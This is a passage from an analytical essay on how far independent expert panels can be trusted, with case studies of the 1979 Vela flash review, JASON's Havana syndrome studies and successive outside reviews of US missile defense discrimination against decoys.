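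The main discrepancy was in the second pulse. The satellite's two light sensors differed in sensitivity, but each reading on one should have corresponded to a fixed reading on the other. This held during the first pulse but not the second, which suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors, but it did not rule out a bomb.

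Many of the government's specialists disagreed. An analyst at Sandia found the signal fully consistent with a small nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and one at Los Alamos saw strong evidence for a bomb. An Air Force contractor judged a nuclear explosion much more likely than any other cause. SRI International, a research institute, estimated that two meteoroids would produce such a signal once in a billion years. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) used SRI's work to put the probability for a single meteoroid below one in a hundred billion. Estimates this small are reliable only if the model is right, and SRI had run out of time to examine some other ways a meteoroid might have produced the signal.

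The most important disputed evidence came from underwater microphones. Press had asked the Naval Research Laboratory to search for other traces of the event. Berman (2019), the laboratory's research director, recalled in *The VELA Incident* that about 30 scientists compared the times at which a loud sound had reached widely separated listening stations. The delays pointed to the Prince Edward Islands, South African territory about 1,200 miles southeast of the mainland. The laboratory sent the White House a report of roughly 300 pages on June 30, 1980, more than five weeks after the panel finished. Earlier that month, Martin (1980) had noted in a State Department memo, *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979*, that the latest acoustic findings "were not fully available" to the panel.

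The missing report cannot fully explain the verdict. The CIA's own Nuclear Intelligence Panel also lacked the complete naval findings, yet its chairman reportedly said that its members had no doubt the flash was a bomb. Ruina's panel had also heard from the naval team early on. Garwin (2019) recalled in *More from a Ruina-panel Member* that only some of the Ruina panel's members had extensive clearances for intelligence satellites.

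They also dismissed some of what they did see. Garwin's notes quote a paper by two physicists, Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright, that gives examples. Alvarez wrote in his autobiography that the members "quickly discarded" supporting evidence from a "wild assemblage of sensors". One item was radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Panofsky dismissed the measurements because he thought the detector had no shielding, but according to De Geer and Wright he was looking at a different detector in the same laboratory.

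Jack Varona, a senior DIA scientist, called the panel's report a whitewash "due to political considerations", according to Martin's memo. Israel was a leading suspect, perhaps with South African help. The administration had a motive for a whitewash, because an Israeli test could have forced the United States to consider sanctions, and Carter had brought about the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt only six months before the flash. Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff member, told Burr and Cohen that a senior State Department official had warned him that he would ruin his reputation if he kept calling the event a nuclear test.

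The White House had a motive, but that does not prove that the motive influenced the panel. Some of the panel's critics were unreliable too. One official came back from a visit to the DIA saying there was a deep hole in the sea floor and two observation towers on the islands. Martin checked with Varona a week later and found no evidence of either.

Garwin denied that there had been any apparent pressure and wrote that he and the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings. He explained that his own odds had changed because months of searching had produced no good confirmation and because the second pulse looked so unlike those of known explosions. Another member told a journalist in 1980 that the panel had begun at four to one in favor of a bomb and ended at four to one against. To justify that drop from 80 percent to 20 percent, the new evidence would have to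 be 16 times as likely without a bomb as with one. In 2019 Garwin still considered the final odds reasonable.

However, Garwin wished the panel had received the naval report, and thought that reading it might well convince him that the flash was a nuclear explosion. The panel heard from the laboratory in December 1980, months after the government had published its conclusions, but Garwin missed that session and never saw the report. He explained that people who join a temporary panel generally lose their need-to-know when they hand in their findings.

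Even Berman, who believed the administration had buried the naval report by classifying it so highly, called Ruina a decent man who honestly believed in the panel's findings. Berman's account also needs caution. He remembered that the flash came ten minutes before sunrise on the islands' highest peak, the usual time for American and Soviet tests, and called this a "smoking gun." De Geer and Wright, who agree with Berman that it was a bomb, put the flash 2 hours and 24 minutes before sunrise there, a difference too large for the mountain's modest height to explain.

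Later work has mostly favored a nuclear test. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a 2017 paper by Wright and De Geer, reexamined the discrepancy between the sensors and found a similar one in the record of a French nuclear test in 1974, where it began about a tenth of a second after the explosion. The panel had compared the Vela flash with 12 earlier explosions but had cut off their records at the point where such divergence normally starts, so the comparison could not settle much. The divergence in the Vela flash still began earlier than normal, which the paper attributed to the satellite's age, citing later sensor tests that showed the same behavior. It also argued that most debris from a meteoroid would have flown away from the sensors' view. The paper's case is good, but checking the acoustic evidence in detail would require the naval report, which was still classified when Garwin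 wrote in 2019.

### Havana syndrome, from 2018

From late 2016, American officials in Cuba reported strange sounds or feelings of pressure, followed by dizziness, headaches and trouble thinking. The suspected cause was first a sonic weapon and later pulsed microwaves. In 2018 the State Department asked JASON to rapidly assess possible sources of "the acoustic and other sensations reported by personnel" and to suggest ways of protecting people in their homes.

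JASON's *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba* (2018) was based on thin evidence. The group had two days of briefings, some medical data and case reports, and recordings from at least eight occasions. It interviewed one embassy employee and did not consider cases outside Cuba. It knew of only one instance in which a recorded sound coincided with the reported onset of symptoms.

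The Jasons concentrated on two phone videos recorded by one person. The sound had a regular pulse, and its frequencies matched the call of the Indies short-tailed cricket in detail once the group allowed for echoes in the room. The group considered worn machinery a less likely source. Other evidence suggested that the sound was real, since it changed when the person opened or closed the back door, and a video call made during it worked normally. In 2019, two academics who analyzed another recording reached the same conclusion about the cricket, according to BuzzFeed News.

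JASON analyzed the recordings well, but they could reveal little about microwaves. Short microwave pulses can slightly heat tissue in the head and make it expand, which a person hears as a click or buzz (the Frey effect). There is no sound in the room for a microphone to record. James Lin, a biomedical engineer who favored the microwave explanation, told BuzzFeed News that the recordings therefore could not have come from real cases. That would keep the microwave explanation possible, but it would also exclude from the real cases the person whose videos JASON analyzed, who said the recorded sound matched the one they remembered.

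JASON found no single source of energy that could explain both the recordings and the reported injuries, and it did not claim that crickets had made anyone ill. It thought psychological effects might account for important parts of the illness, and it left open the possibility that an adversary had used harmless sounds to hide another method of attack.

The Washington Times (2023) reported that the State Department later dismissed the study, partly because it relied on scant data and lacked "broad access to information". This complaint is strange because the department itself had commissioned a rapid study and arranged the panel's access.

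In 2021 the department gave JASON a much broader task. The group was to examine all available studies and documents, try to identify what had caused the effects, and set a threshold of credibility for the competing theories. JASON's *An Analysis of Data and Hypotheses Related to the Embassy Incidents* (2022) drew on accounts of nearly 200 incidents in several countries. The Jasons thought that common illnesses or something ordinary in the surroundings could explain 85 to 90 percent of them, which left 20 to 30 with no straightforward explanation.

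They then worked out that a weapon in those cases would have to act through walls from tens of meters away, affect an area of a few square meters, and leave phones and televisions working. These requirements ruled out sound, ionizing radiation, and radio waves outside the band from 500 megahertz to 30 gigahertz. The group could not exclude short pulses within that band but judged them unlikely. No well-documented mechanism would let focused radio energy cause lasting damage without also making the skin feel hot.

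In this study, JASON wrote that it was "not possible to conclude at this time" that anyone had deliberately caused physical harm, which could be true even if a real attack had left few traces. Some accounts say the study found no compelling evidence of a directed-energy attack, but JASON used the words "no compelling evidence" for something narrower, traumatic brain injury in early results from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

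The medical evidence could easily have hidden a small group of injured people, because NIH gave JASON combined results for 65 patients, not individual records. Suppose that 15 percent of the patients had a real injury that shifted some test score by one standard deviation. The average for all 65 would move by 0.15 standard deviations, but chance alone typically moves such an average by about 0.12, so the injury's effect could not be distinguished from chance. JASON also pointed out that running many tests without a clear hypothesis produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent.

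A rival panel of experts from inside and outside the government reported to the intelligence agencies in 2022. It received more than 1,000 classified documents and interviewed patients and their physicians. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Complementary Efforts on Anomalous Health Incidents*, the panel called the symptoms "genuine and compelling" and concluded that pulsed electromagnetic energy "plausibly explains" the core features of the cases. It also concluded that psychological and social factors alone could not explain those features.

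The two panels were closer on the physics than their headlines suggested. Both rejected ionizing radiation and sound from a distance as causes, and both kept pulsed radio energy as a possibility. JASON asked whether the evidence was good enough to conclude that there had been an attack, while the rival panel asked what could plausibly have produced the symptoms, which is a much lower standard. They disagreed about the patients. The rival panel gave weight to a few people whose early blood samples had shown brief signs of possible nerve-cell injury. The rival panel did not consider whether a foreign government was involved.

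The intelligence agencies took up that question and announced in March 2023 that they could not link a foreign adversary to any of the incidents (Merchant, 2023, *‘Havana syndrome’ brain injuries in hundreds of U.S. overseas staff*). The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* cited JASON's review of the NIH data as one sign that the medical evidence pointed less toward an attack than it had before. JASON had warned that the NIH study was unfinished and that NIH might reach a different conclusion.

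The government withdrew that position on June 11, 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, rescinded the 2023 assessment and its January 2025 successor. Both had found a foreign adversary's involvement "very unlikely". Gabbard's office said that they had left out evidence selectively and relied on an "ethically flawed medical study", according to *Outgoing DNI Tulsi Gabbard rescinds ‘ethically flawed’ Biden-era Havana Syndrome findings* (Nava, 2026). The withdrawal does not establish that an attack happened. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a government task force was investigating in July. On December 8, Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee published a critical report, which former officers welcomed as proof that the government had abandoned them, according to *Havana syndrome victims say new report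 proves the CIA betrayed them* (Raw Story, 2026).

### How the three remits compare

The SKIPJACK panel had the narrowest remit and gave the most accurate answer. It could judge the cipher because it saw all of it. The danger was that a buyer or a member of Congress would hear that outside experts had approved Clipper, when they had approved only one part of it. The Ruina panel's main question was as broad as the decision the White House faced, but its tasks started with harmless explanations, and its final report came before the most detailed evidence against those explanations. JASON's first Havana remit was fairly broad on paper, but in practice it narrowed to the recordings, because a group of physicists could solve that part of the problem in a summer.

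The second Havana study had a wide remit but could not settle much because its sponsor had not collected the data needed to answer the broader question.

The value of a reassuring report depends on how likely the panel was to notice the problem if it existed. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a problem, and the panel never raises a false alarm. If the panel would catch the problem nine times out of ten, a reassuring report lowers that chance to about 9 percent. If it would catch the problem only two times out of ten, the chance falls to 44 percent. If the problem lies outside what the panel examined, the chance stays at 50 percent, however distinguished the members are.

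By this measure, the SKIPJACK interim report provided good evidence about shortcut attacks but none about the LEAF. The Cuban recordings were strong evidence against a loud sonic weapon but almost none against silent microwaves. The Vela case is harder to judge. Press's memo gave weight to the lack of corroboration, but Varona told Martin that a small explosion near the surface of that remote ocean would not necessarily have left detectable radioactive debris. If he was right, finding no debris was only weak evidence against a bomb.

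Sponsors could fix part of this with little effort. They could require every panel to list what it did not examine, as Brickell and colleagues did without being told to, and to estimate the chance that it missed a problem. They could also restore members' access when important evidence arrives late. Garwin wrote that he would have welcomed an invitation to review the naval report at any time since 1980.

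## Testing a secret technical claim: missile defense

A favorable report on a weapon is worth more if the reviewers tested the weapon themselves than if they checked someone else's test. Outside scientists have reviewed American missile defense many times since the 1980s, with very different amounts of data, time and access. Most of them ran into the same problem of discrimination, or telling a warhead apart from decoys and debris.

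### Why discrimination matters so much

A long-range missile is under power for only the first few minutes of its flight, called the boost phase. After the motors burn out, it releases one or more warheads, which coast through space during the midcourse phase and fall through the atmosphere in the terminal phase. A committee of the National Academies calculated in 2012 that a liquid-fueled missile flying from central Iran to the US East Coast would burn for about 250 seconds of a 40-minute flight.

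The midcourse phase gives a defender the most time and lets interceptors at a few sites protect a whole continent, but it is also when decoys work best. Space has no air to slow the lighter object, so a balloon and a warhead that leave the missile together travel together. Drag separates them only below about 100 kilometers, when little time is left. The attacker may not need decoys, because the missile's own fuel tanks, spent stages and scraps of insulation travel with the warhead.

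Radars on the ground or on ships measure how each object reflects radio waves, and an infrared sensor on the interceptor measures the heat it gives off. Software compares these measurements with those expected from a warhead and ranks the objects. The interceptor then has to aim for one, since it carries no explosive and destroys a warhead by colliding with it.

An invented example shows how much that choice matters. One warhead travels among nine decoys that the defender cannot distinguish from it. The defender fires four interceptors at four different objects, and each has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. The chance that one of them is aimed at the warhead is 4 in 10, so the chance of destroying the warhead is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent.

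If the defender knew which object was the warhead, it could fire all four interceptors at it. If each interceptor has a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, so the chance of success is about 99.8 percent. This assumes that the failures are independent. If all four shared the same hidden defects, the chance of success could be as low as 80 percent.

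Even perfect interceptors would raise the chance of success for a defender who has to guess only from 32 to 40 percent. With the original interceptors, ten more decoys would cut it to 16 percent. A flight test against a lone target measures only the interceptor's 80 percent hit rate. An agency could therefore pass a long series of such tests with a defense that would fail about two times out of three against decoys.

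### Brilliant Pebbles, 1989

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, begun in 1983, had this problem from the start. An Army Science Board panel (1989) noted that the planned system would destroy most warheads in midcourse, identifying them by what the panel called "hoped-for" differences. One way to avoid the problem was to hit each missile during boost, before it released anything. Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, proposed doing this with thousands of small orbiting interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles. Each would find and ram a missile without outside direction.

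JASON studied Brilliant Pebbles in June and July of 1989, and accounts of its verdict conflict. A 2019 article in *Science*, excerpted by the blog Opinion Dominion (2019), said the group judged the program unsound. But Donald Baucom, the missile defense organization's own historian, reported in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (2004) that JASON's study leader told the program's director in August 1989 that there were no "show-stoppers" or fatal flaws. Baucom quotes both the briefing and the written report.

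Baucom had an institutional loyalty, but in the passages he quotes from its executive summary, JASON does not call the program unsound. JASON wrote that research on such interceptors "deserves continuing support" and that trying to let them operate on their own made sense. It also listed serious problems: readily available technology might not perform well enough, commercial parts were not built to survive nearby nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union might find effective countermeasures. JASON named six types of countermeasure that needed more study and said that only a full contest between teams attacking and defending the system, with the best people on both sides, could settle the question of countermeasures.

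On the evidence of the summary, JASON approved further research on a weapon that it did not know would work, which is neither a verdict of "unsound" nor an unqualified endorsement. Harsher judgments may appear elsewhere in the report, or some Jasons may have been blunter in conversation.

O'Dean Judd, the program's chief scientist, helped set up the JASON review. He told Baucom in 2001 that he had already been certain the concept was sound, and that agreement from a body as prestigious as JASON would provide important validation. Some people had opposed the review because they expected JASON to be biased against the program. JASON wrote that there did not "appear to be any obvious" show-stopper, and that several problems remained. Judd said the phrase about show-stoppers was meant as a categorical endorsement that the press could not misconstrue, but JASON's wording was more cautious than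 that.

Officials reported the finding with less caution as it moved up the government. In June 1990 the defense secretary sent Congress the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative*. His cover letter said that JASON and the Defense Science Board had found no technical "showstoppers" and had recommended improvements, which the program was adopting. He did not mention countermeasures when discussing the reviews. He also wrote that Brilliant Pebbles could save $14 billion.

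The program had run an attack-and-defense exercise in the second half of 1989. Its contractors concluded that Brilliant Pebbles faced only the countermeasures that every other space-based part of the system faced. That finding is reassuring only if the other parts could cope with them.

Flight tests never settled whether JASON had been too generous. The first test, in August 1990, lost its data link after 81 seconds because of a fault outside the interceptor package. *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, concluded that estimates of the weapon's effectiveness rested on many unproven assumptions. The program shrank to a technology demonstration in January 1993, a change that Department of Defense auditors attributed to limits Congress had placed on development and funding. The auditors put the program's cost at nearly $1.1 billion by that November.

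### The check of TRW's software

By the mid-1990s the Pentagon had moved on to ground-based interceptors, which had to tell warheads from decoys. Boeing was developing one of two competing kill vehicles, the part that separates from the rocket and hits the warhead. Its subcontractor TRW wrote the discrimination software. In February 1996 Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, reported that a planned addition to the software could not extract the key features of some target objects, and demanded that the company tell the government. TRW fired her in March. She sued in April under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud, and later added claims about the software as a whole.

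In June 1997 Boeing's sensor flew past a mock warhead and eight decoys. TRW later ran its software on the recorded data and reported that the software had ranked the mock warhead first. Schwartz alleged that the company had misrepresented this result too. GAO examined the test and what followed in *Missile Defense* (2002), and dealt with the fraud case in a companion report with the same main title and year.

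Nichols Research, a contractor that already helped the program office oversee the work, did the first outside check. It found that the software met Boeing's requirements in nearly all of its simulations. But Nichols had given the software perfect advance knowledge of how the simulated warhead and decoys would look, and never used data from the real flight. A Pentagon fraud investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so in 1998 the program office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team.

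The Strategic Defense Initiative had set up this standing pool of experts in 1988. The five people assigned to the job came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Livermore and the Aerospace Corporation, all federally funded research centers. They had two months and had to use available data. The program office largely assumed they were independent, reasoning that such centers exist to give the government objective advice and that their contracts required it.

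The team studied the mathematics of the software, wrote its own versions of the critical functions and ran them on signals from the flight. It got essentially the same results as TRW. In January 1999 the team reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, although it had weaknesses. The team also predicted that the software would pick out the warhead in a coming intercept test if the targets behaved as expected.

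But the team worked from signals that Boeing had processed and TRW had processed again, not from the sensor's raw data. These signals covered about a third of what the sensor had collected. To work out how each object should look, the team used 200 of the 1,000 simulations that TRW had run. Because the team started from the contractors' processed data, its check could catch mistakes in the software or arithmetic, but it could not reveal whether the contractors had chosen or processed the data badly. GAO therefore concluded that the team had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim.

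TRW had left out signals from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was unstable, and from the last few seconds. In an April 1998 addendum, the contractors included a few more seconds from near the end. During those seconds, the software began to rank a decoy higher, though it still ranked the mock warhead first. GAO could not determine whether the rest of the omitted data was usable or would have changed the ranking.

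The engineering team believed TRW had stopped using the sensor's data when objects began to leave its view, but GAO found that TRW had stopped several seconds earlier. Boeing said this was because the images had blurred as the sensor flew past, which would not happen on a real interceptor heading straight for its target.

A member of the team defended using the contractors' data by saying that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with it. That is a fair answer to the question the team had received. Then in May 2000, Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, alleged tampering in a letter to the White House. He also argued that the simplest decoys could defeat the system. GAO could not settle this either, because it lacked the people and computers to rerun the analysis.

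The team warned that the software was fragile. Its performance could degrade badly if the objects did not look as predicted, and the team doubted that the United States would always have such good information about an enemy's decoys. But in March 1999 the Justice Department declined to join the fraud lawsuit. According to GAO, it relied mainly on the Nichols study and the Phase One study, which was a two-month check of processed data.

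Meanwhile, advice from another outside panel was making the flight tests easier. In February 1998 the panel, led by Larry Welch, president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, concluded that the program should show it could hit a simple target before trying to pick one out from decoys. This made sense as engineering because several programs had repeatedly failed to hit anything. Officials and contractors disagreed about how much to simplify the tests. Boeing wanted four objects. Raytheon, which was developing the competing kill vehicle, was willing to test against all nine and thought that revising its software for a smaller set would add risk.

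The program manager settled on the mock warhead and one large balloon, and the first three intercept attempts, from October 1999 to July 2000, used this pair. An interceptor choosing at random would pick the right object half the time here, compared with one time in nine under the original plan. A program can reasonably start with easy tests, as long as nobody later cites them as evidence that the system can handle hard ones.

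### The Red Team that became the Black Team

The Missile Defense Agency, which took over the program in 2002, later paid for a much more aggressive review. The Institute for Defense Analyses organized a group of scientists from outside the agency to attack the agency's theory of discrimination and countermeasures. This group, called the Red Team, began with no inside knowledge of the agency's technology. The agency later gave the team that knowledge, and it continued its attacks as the Black Team. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010) describes this work in one paragraph and a footnote.

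Reviewers benefit from starting without inside knowledge. Those who begin with a week of briefings learn the program's assumptions along with its facts, and may come to share them. Those who start without briefings have to think more like a foreign engineer trying to get a warhead through. They will waste some effort on attacks the system already handles, but once they are given inside knowledge, they can drop those and concentrate on the ones that might work.

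JASON wrote that the agency's approach to discrimination "changed radically" in 2006, after the Black Team's recommendations. The agency abandoned some long-held assumptions for a more realistic view of the threat and immediately began new programs. It had paid for the review and still accepted an unwelcome result, which is good evidence that sponsors do not always capture their reviewers. But JASON did not say publicly which assumptions the agency had abandoned, so outsiders cannot judge how large the correction was.

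The correction also came late, after the agency had installed expensive radars and interceptors designed around the old approach and signed contracts it could not easily change. Four years later, JASON warned that the new plans might fall behind the threat.

### JASON's discrimination study, 2010

Congress ordered JASON's study in the defense authorization act for 2010. The act told JASON to examine the "discrimination capabilities and limitations" of the missile defense system, both existing and planned. The Missile Defense Agency paid for the study but could not drop "limitations" from the question, because the law had set it. JASON thanked the agency for full access to the information it needed. The report was classified, with a short unclassified summary dated August 3, 2010.

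JASON concentrated on two systems that intercept warheads in midcourse. One used ground-based interceptors to protect the United States from long-range missiles. The other, Aegis, used missiles on Navy ships, and the government planned to put it on land in Europe as well. JASON left out systems that work during boost or in the terminal phase, because distinguishing warheads from other objects matters less in those phases.

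JASON wrote at the start of its summary that an attacker with reasonable time, money and skill can in principle field countermeasures that the defender cannot handle "at any reasonable marginal cost". A country that can build a long-range missile can probably add a few decoy balloons for much less than the defender has to spend on telling them from warheads. JASON still thought missile defense could be useful, and that the defender should try to make countermeasures difficult, costly and uncertain, so that an enemy might avoid the best ones or not attack at all.

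Besides using decoys, an attacker can build warheads that maneuver out of the interceptor's way in space or swerve as they enter the atmosphere. The simplest method is to fire many missiles at once. A countermeasure can even be accidental. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles tended to break up as they came down, and the wobbling wreckage confused the Patriot defenses.

JASON then explained why the test record looked better than the system was. The government had exempted the Missile Defense Agency from some of the Pentagon's usual rules for buying and testing weapons because the missile threat seemed to be growing fast. The agency came to run its flight tests to meet schedules. It could not easily repeat a failed test, and a substantial number failed because the target malfunctioned. After 2007, a new oversight board with members from the Defense and State departments and the National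 Security Council restructured the tests, and the agency learned more from them. By 2010 the agency had a good record of hitting test warheads, but "under conditions that often do not challenge" the system's ability to tell warheads from other objects.

In the worked example, the agency had good evidence about the 80 percent and much less about the 40 percent. This was the most useful finding in the summary, and reaching it required no new physics, only knowledge of which objects had flown in each test. But the agency had little reason to publicize it, and few people outside the program had both the full list of objects and the expertise to interpret it.

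Some of JASON's other findings favored the agency. The sea-based radar worked well, and Aegis was technically sound against the older threats it was designed for. JASON also admitted that "much remains to be learned" about how practical and effective countermeasures would be, so a poor country might find good decoys harder to build and deploy than physicists expect. In the 1997 flight, one of the contractors' own balloons inflated only partly and drifted out of position. However, JASON found that the agency was "not agile and flexible" and might not keep up with an opponent developing new decoys, and that in some areas its spending did not match the changing threat.

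In its last finding, JASON credited the agency with setting up some small review bodies and Red Teams. But nobody else in the United States did comparable work in missile defense, so no rival had the knowledge and authority to "review, test, and challenge" the agency's technical programs.

JASON proposed to create such rivals. It recommended that the agency form alliances with government-sponsored laboratories and academic groups that would know its programs from the inside but act independently of it, within broad guidelines about its mission. They would receive money to review programs, run simulations, develop alternative ideas and attack the system as Red Teams. They would not work like ordinary contractors, who follow detailed proposals. Three jobs were to come first:

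- An independent agency would run a countermeasures program. It would design decoys and other countermeasures, simulate how well they worked and, where this seemed warranted, build them and fly them against real interceptors.
- The agency would assign staff to work with intelligence analysts, so that each side understood what was known about foreign missiles.
- An independent group of statisticians would study how best to use the interceptors, including against large raids, while taking account of uncertainty about the threat.

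The countermeasures program was the strongest of these ideas because it would have provided a measurement missing from the tests. If people outside the agency built the decoys, the results would directly measure how well the interceptor could distinguish them from a warhead. A program office that designs its own decoys knows what they will look like, and the engineering team had warned in 1999 that TRW's software depended on such knowledge.

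One weakness of the proposal was that the Missile Defense Agency would have funded its own critics, who would also have needed its cooperation to take part in flight tests. An agency that disliked their findings could have cut their budget or kept them out of tests by claiming the schedule was full. Direct funding from Congress would have reduced that danger. The Jasons, most of whom were professors, also had some self-interest in recommending a larger role for academic groups, although the agency's good experience with the Black Team supported the recommendation.

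JASON wrote that the evidence for some of its findings was only in the classified report. A reader of the summary therefore learns that the tests were too easy but gets no estimate of how often the system would pick the right object. JASON criticized the agency even though the agency had paid for the study and cooperated with it, so the study is a fairly good example of independent challenge. But it had little chance to influence public debate, because the government did not release the summary until October 2016, under the Freedom of Information Act. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the release, could not tell whether the agency had followed the advice.

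### Early intercept and the agency's corrections, 2011

Around 2010 the Missile Defense Agency was promoting "early intercept", hitting a missile soon after its motors burned out. An interceptor that arrived before the missile released its decoys would not have to tell them from the warhead. In December 2009 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board to study whether this was feasible. Retired Admiral William Fallon and retired General Lester Lyles led the task force, which reported in September 2011 in *Science and Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense Feasibility* (Fallon and Lyles 2011).

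The task force looked less independent than JASON. One member worked for the defense contractor Northrop Grumman and several were private consultants. A colonel from the Missile Defense Agency served as executive secretary, and the agency gave half of the 28 briefings. The task force still rejected the agency's idea. It found that most American and foreign missiles had begun releasing their payloads well within 100 seconds of burnout. Hitting the missiles before release began would take "Herculean effort" and was not realistic even under the most optimistic assumptions.

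Fallon and Lyles otherwise supported the agency. They judged that its plans for regional defense, especially in Europe, were feasible and on course. They preferred three more traditional goals: enough room and time to fire, check the result and fire again; large defended areas; and a high chance of a kill with each shot. They did not analyze discrimination in detail but wrote that its importance "cannot be overemphasized". The cost figures they received help to explain why, since the agency put the price of one ground-based interceptor at about $70 million. Firing one at each of the ten objects in the worked example would cost about $700 million and give an 80 percent chance of stopping one warhead.

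The agency's director, Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, replied on November 30 in a memo reproduced on a private website as the Missile Defense Agency's *Final Report of the Defense Science Board (DSB) Task Force on Science* (2011). He agreed with most of the technical content, but in an attached table of 22 comments he asked the board to delete several statements that early intercept was not a useful goal. In three places he supplied new text. One passage would have replaced the task force's main conclusion with a statement that the task force found the agency's approach to regional defense sound. According to the table, this change "eliminates discussion of definition" and focuses on the favorable finding.

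O'Reilly made a serious argument about the definition of early intercept. The Pentagon's instructions had defined it as lasting until the missile released its final warhead or decoy. The task force used a cutoff of 100 seconds, although its own chart showed some releases as late as 500 seconds after burnout. He also argued that the threat of early intercept could force an enemy to release decoys hastily, which would make them less accurate and give sensors longer to watch them. These might be real benefits, but decoys will often already surround the warhead when an interceptor arrives after 300 seconds, so it would still have to distinguish the warhead from the decoys.

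The agency also caught a numerical mistake. The task force had written that firing three interceptors, each with an 85 percent chance of a hit, at every one of 30 missiles would give a 50 percent chance of stopping them all. If the shots are independent, the chance is about 90 percent. O'Reilly proposed changing 85 to 75 percent, which he said would reproduce the task force's results. That change roughly reproduces the result for four interceptors per missile, but for three it gives 62 percent instead of 50.

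This exchange shows why sponsors should comment on reports, but correcting a number is different from rewriting an independent panel's conclusion to praise the sponsor. The under secretary of defense had asked for comments, and the board posted the report online before O'Reilly sent his. The published version kept the conclusions he wanted to remove. If he had seen a confidential draft, outsiders might never have known what the task force originally wrote.

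### The National Academies report and its critics, 2012

Congress had also asked the National Academies to compare boost-phase defense with the alternatives. The committee's leaders were not hostile to missile defense. *Report recommends cost-effective plan to strengthen US defense against ballistic missile attacks* (2012), the Academies' announcement, identifies them as David Montague, a retired president of Lockheed Martin's missile division, and Walter Slocombe, a former under secretary of defense for policy. The committee read classified reports and received briefings, but it also estimated costs itself and ran four computer models of missiles and interceptors. This let it check claims that the Phase One Engineering Team would have had to accept from a contractor.

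The committee advised the Pentagon to stop spending on boost-phase systems, because interceptors would have to be too close to the launch site. Putting interceptors in orbit would solve that problem, but the system would cost at least ten times as much as any alternative, and an enemy could exhaust it by launching several missiles together. Early intercept would come too late to avoid the decoys. The committee called it a "hard fact" that any practical defense would have to tell warheads from decoys in midcourse.

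The committee was alarmed by how little the agency seemed to know about its own evidence. The United States had recorded infrared measurements of warheads and decoys for 40 years, but much of this data was no longer being used. The committee could find nobody at the agency who could present or explain the data from two major experiments, let alone the data from interceptor flight tests. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, added that the committee had to track down the people who had done the experiments, because the agency had ended their funding and lost their expertise (Coyle (2013), in *Back to the Drawing Board*). JASON had worried that nobody outside the agency could challenge its work, and by this account the agency had also lost some of its own ability to check it.

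The National Academies committee was more hopeful about a solution than this might suggest. It thought the existing system could handle an early North Korean attack if it worked as designed. For harder threats, it proposed simultaneously tracking the objects with powerful radars and the interceptor's own infrared sensor for several minutes, and firing again if the first shot failed. It also wanted a new interceptor and a site in the northeastern United States. Even with these changes, it did not promise success. When asked, in effect, whether the defense would work against likely threats, the panel answered "it depends", according to Collina's *Report Critiques U.S. Missile Defense*.

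The committee last met in July 2011, and the Academies published its report on September 11, 2012. Coyle attributed the 14-month gap to a review by the Missile Defense Agency. The National Research Council's report, *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), records in its opening pages that the agency approved it for public release. Some of the time may have gone to the Academies' own editing and peer review.

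The delay affected a congressional hearing in March 2012, when Representative Loretta Sanchez asked O'Reilly about discrimination and he pointed to a planned satellite system. The committee's unpublished report recommended canceling that system, partly because it would contribute little to discrimination. According to Coyle, O'Reilly did not mention the committee's conclusions, which Sanchez already knew. The committee's leaders sent her subcommittee a short version of the report in April.

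Outsiders attacked the report within nine days of its publication. Postol, the physicist who had challenged the 1997 test, and George Lewis argued in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) that the radars the committee wanted were far too small to identify warheads at the necessary distances. If they were right, the committee's main answer to the decoy problem would fail. They also accused the committee of assuming slow interceptors and fast-burning enemy missiles, and estimated that these assumptions had cut the range of a boost-phase defense by a factor of three to four.

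Lewis and Postol's criticism needed checking too. They had cited a 2004 American Physical Society study for faster interceptors, but SpaceNews pointed out that the study doubted such interceptors were feasible. The study had also found boost-phase defense impractical. SpaceNews did not settle the more damaging argument, about radar size. Lewis and Postol said they had raised their concerns with the Academies before publication and were told there were "no bureaucratic mechanisms" for considering them.

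JASON's discrimination study could not be tested by this kind of public argument. JASON may have had better data and may well have been right, but in 2012 no outside physicist could check even the study's summary. The National Academies left some further analysis in a classified annex but put most of their reasoning in an unclassified report, so critics could identify and dispute particular assumptions.

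Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, revives the idea of orbiting interceptors that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. The earlier reviews suggest asking who outside the program has designed the countermeasures and whether the interceptors have been flight-tested against them.

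## Who controls the report: plutonium pits and reactor safety

A finished JASON report belongs to its sponsor, which can act on it, ignore it, publish it or withhold it. The public waited six years for the short summary of the 2010 missile defense study. In 2019 DARPA rejected an appeal to release "Counterspace", an unclassified JASON report from 2016. According to the Federation of American Scientists, DARPA said the report was part of internal deliberations and contained information covered by arms export controls.

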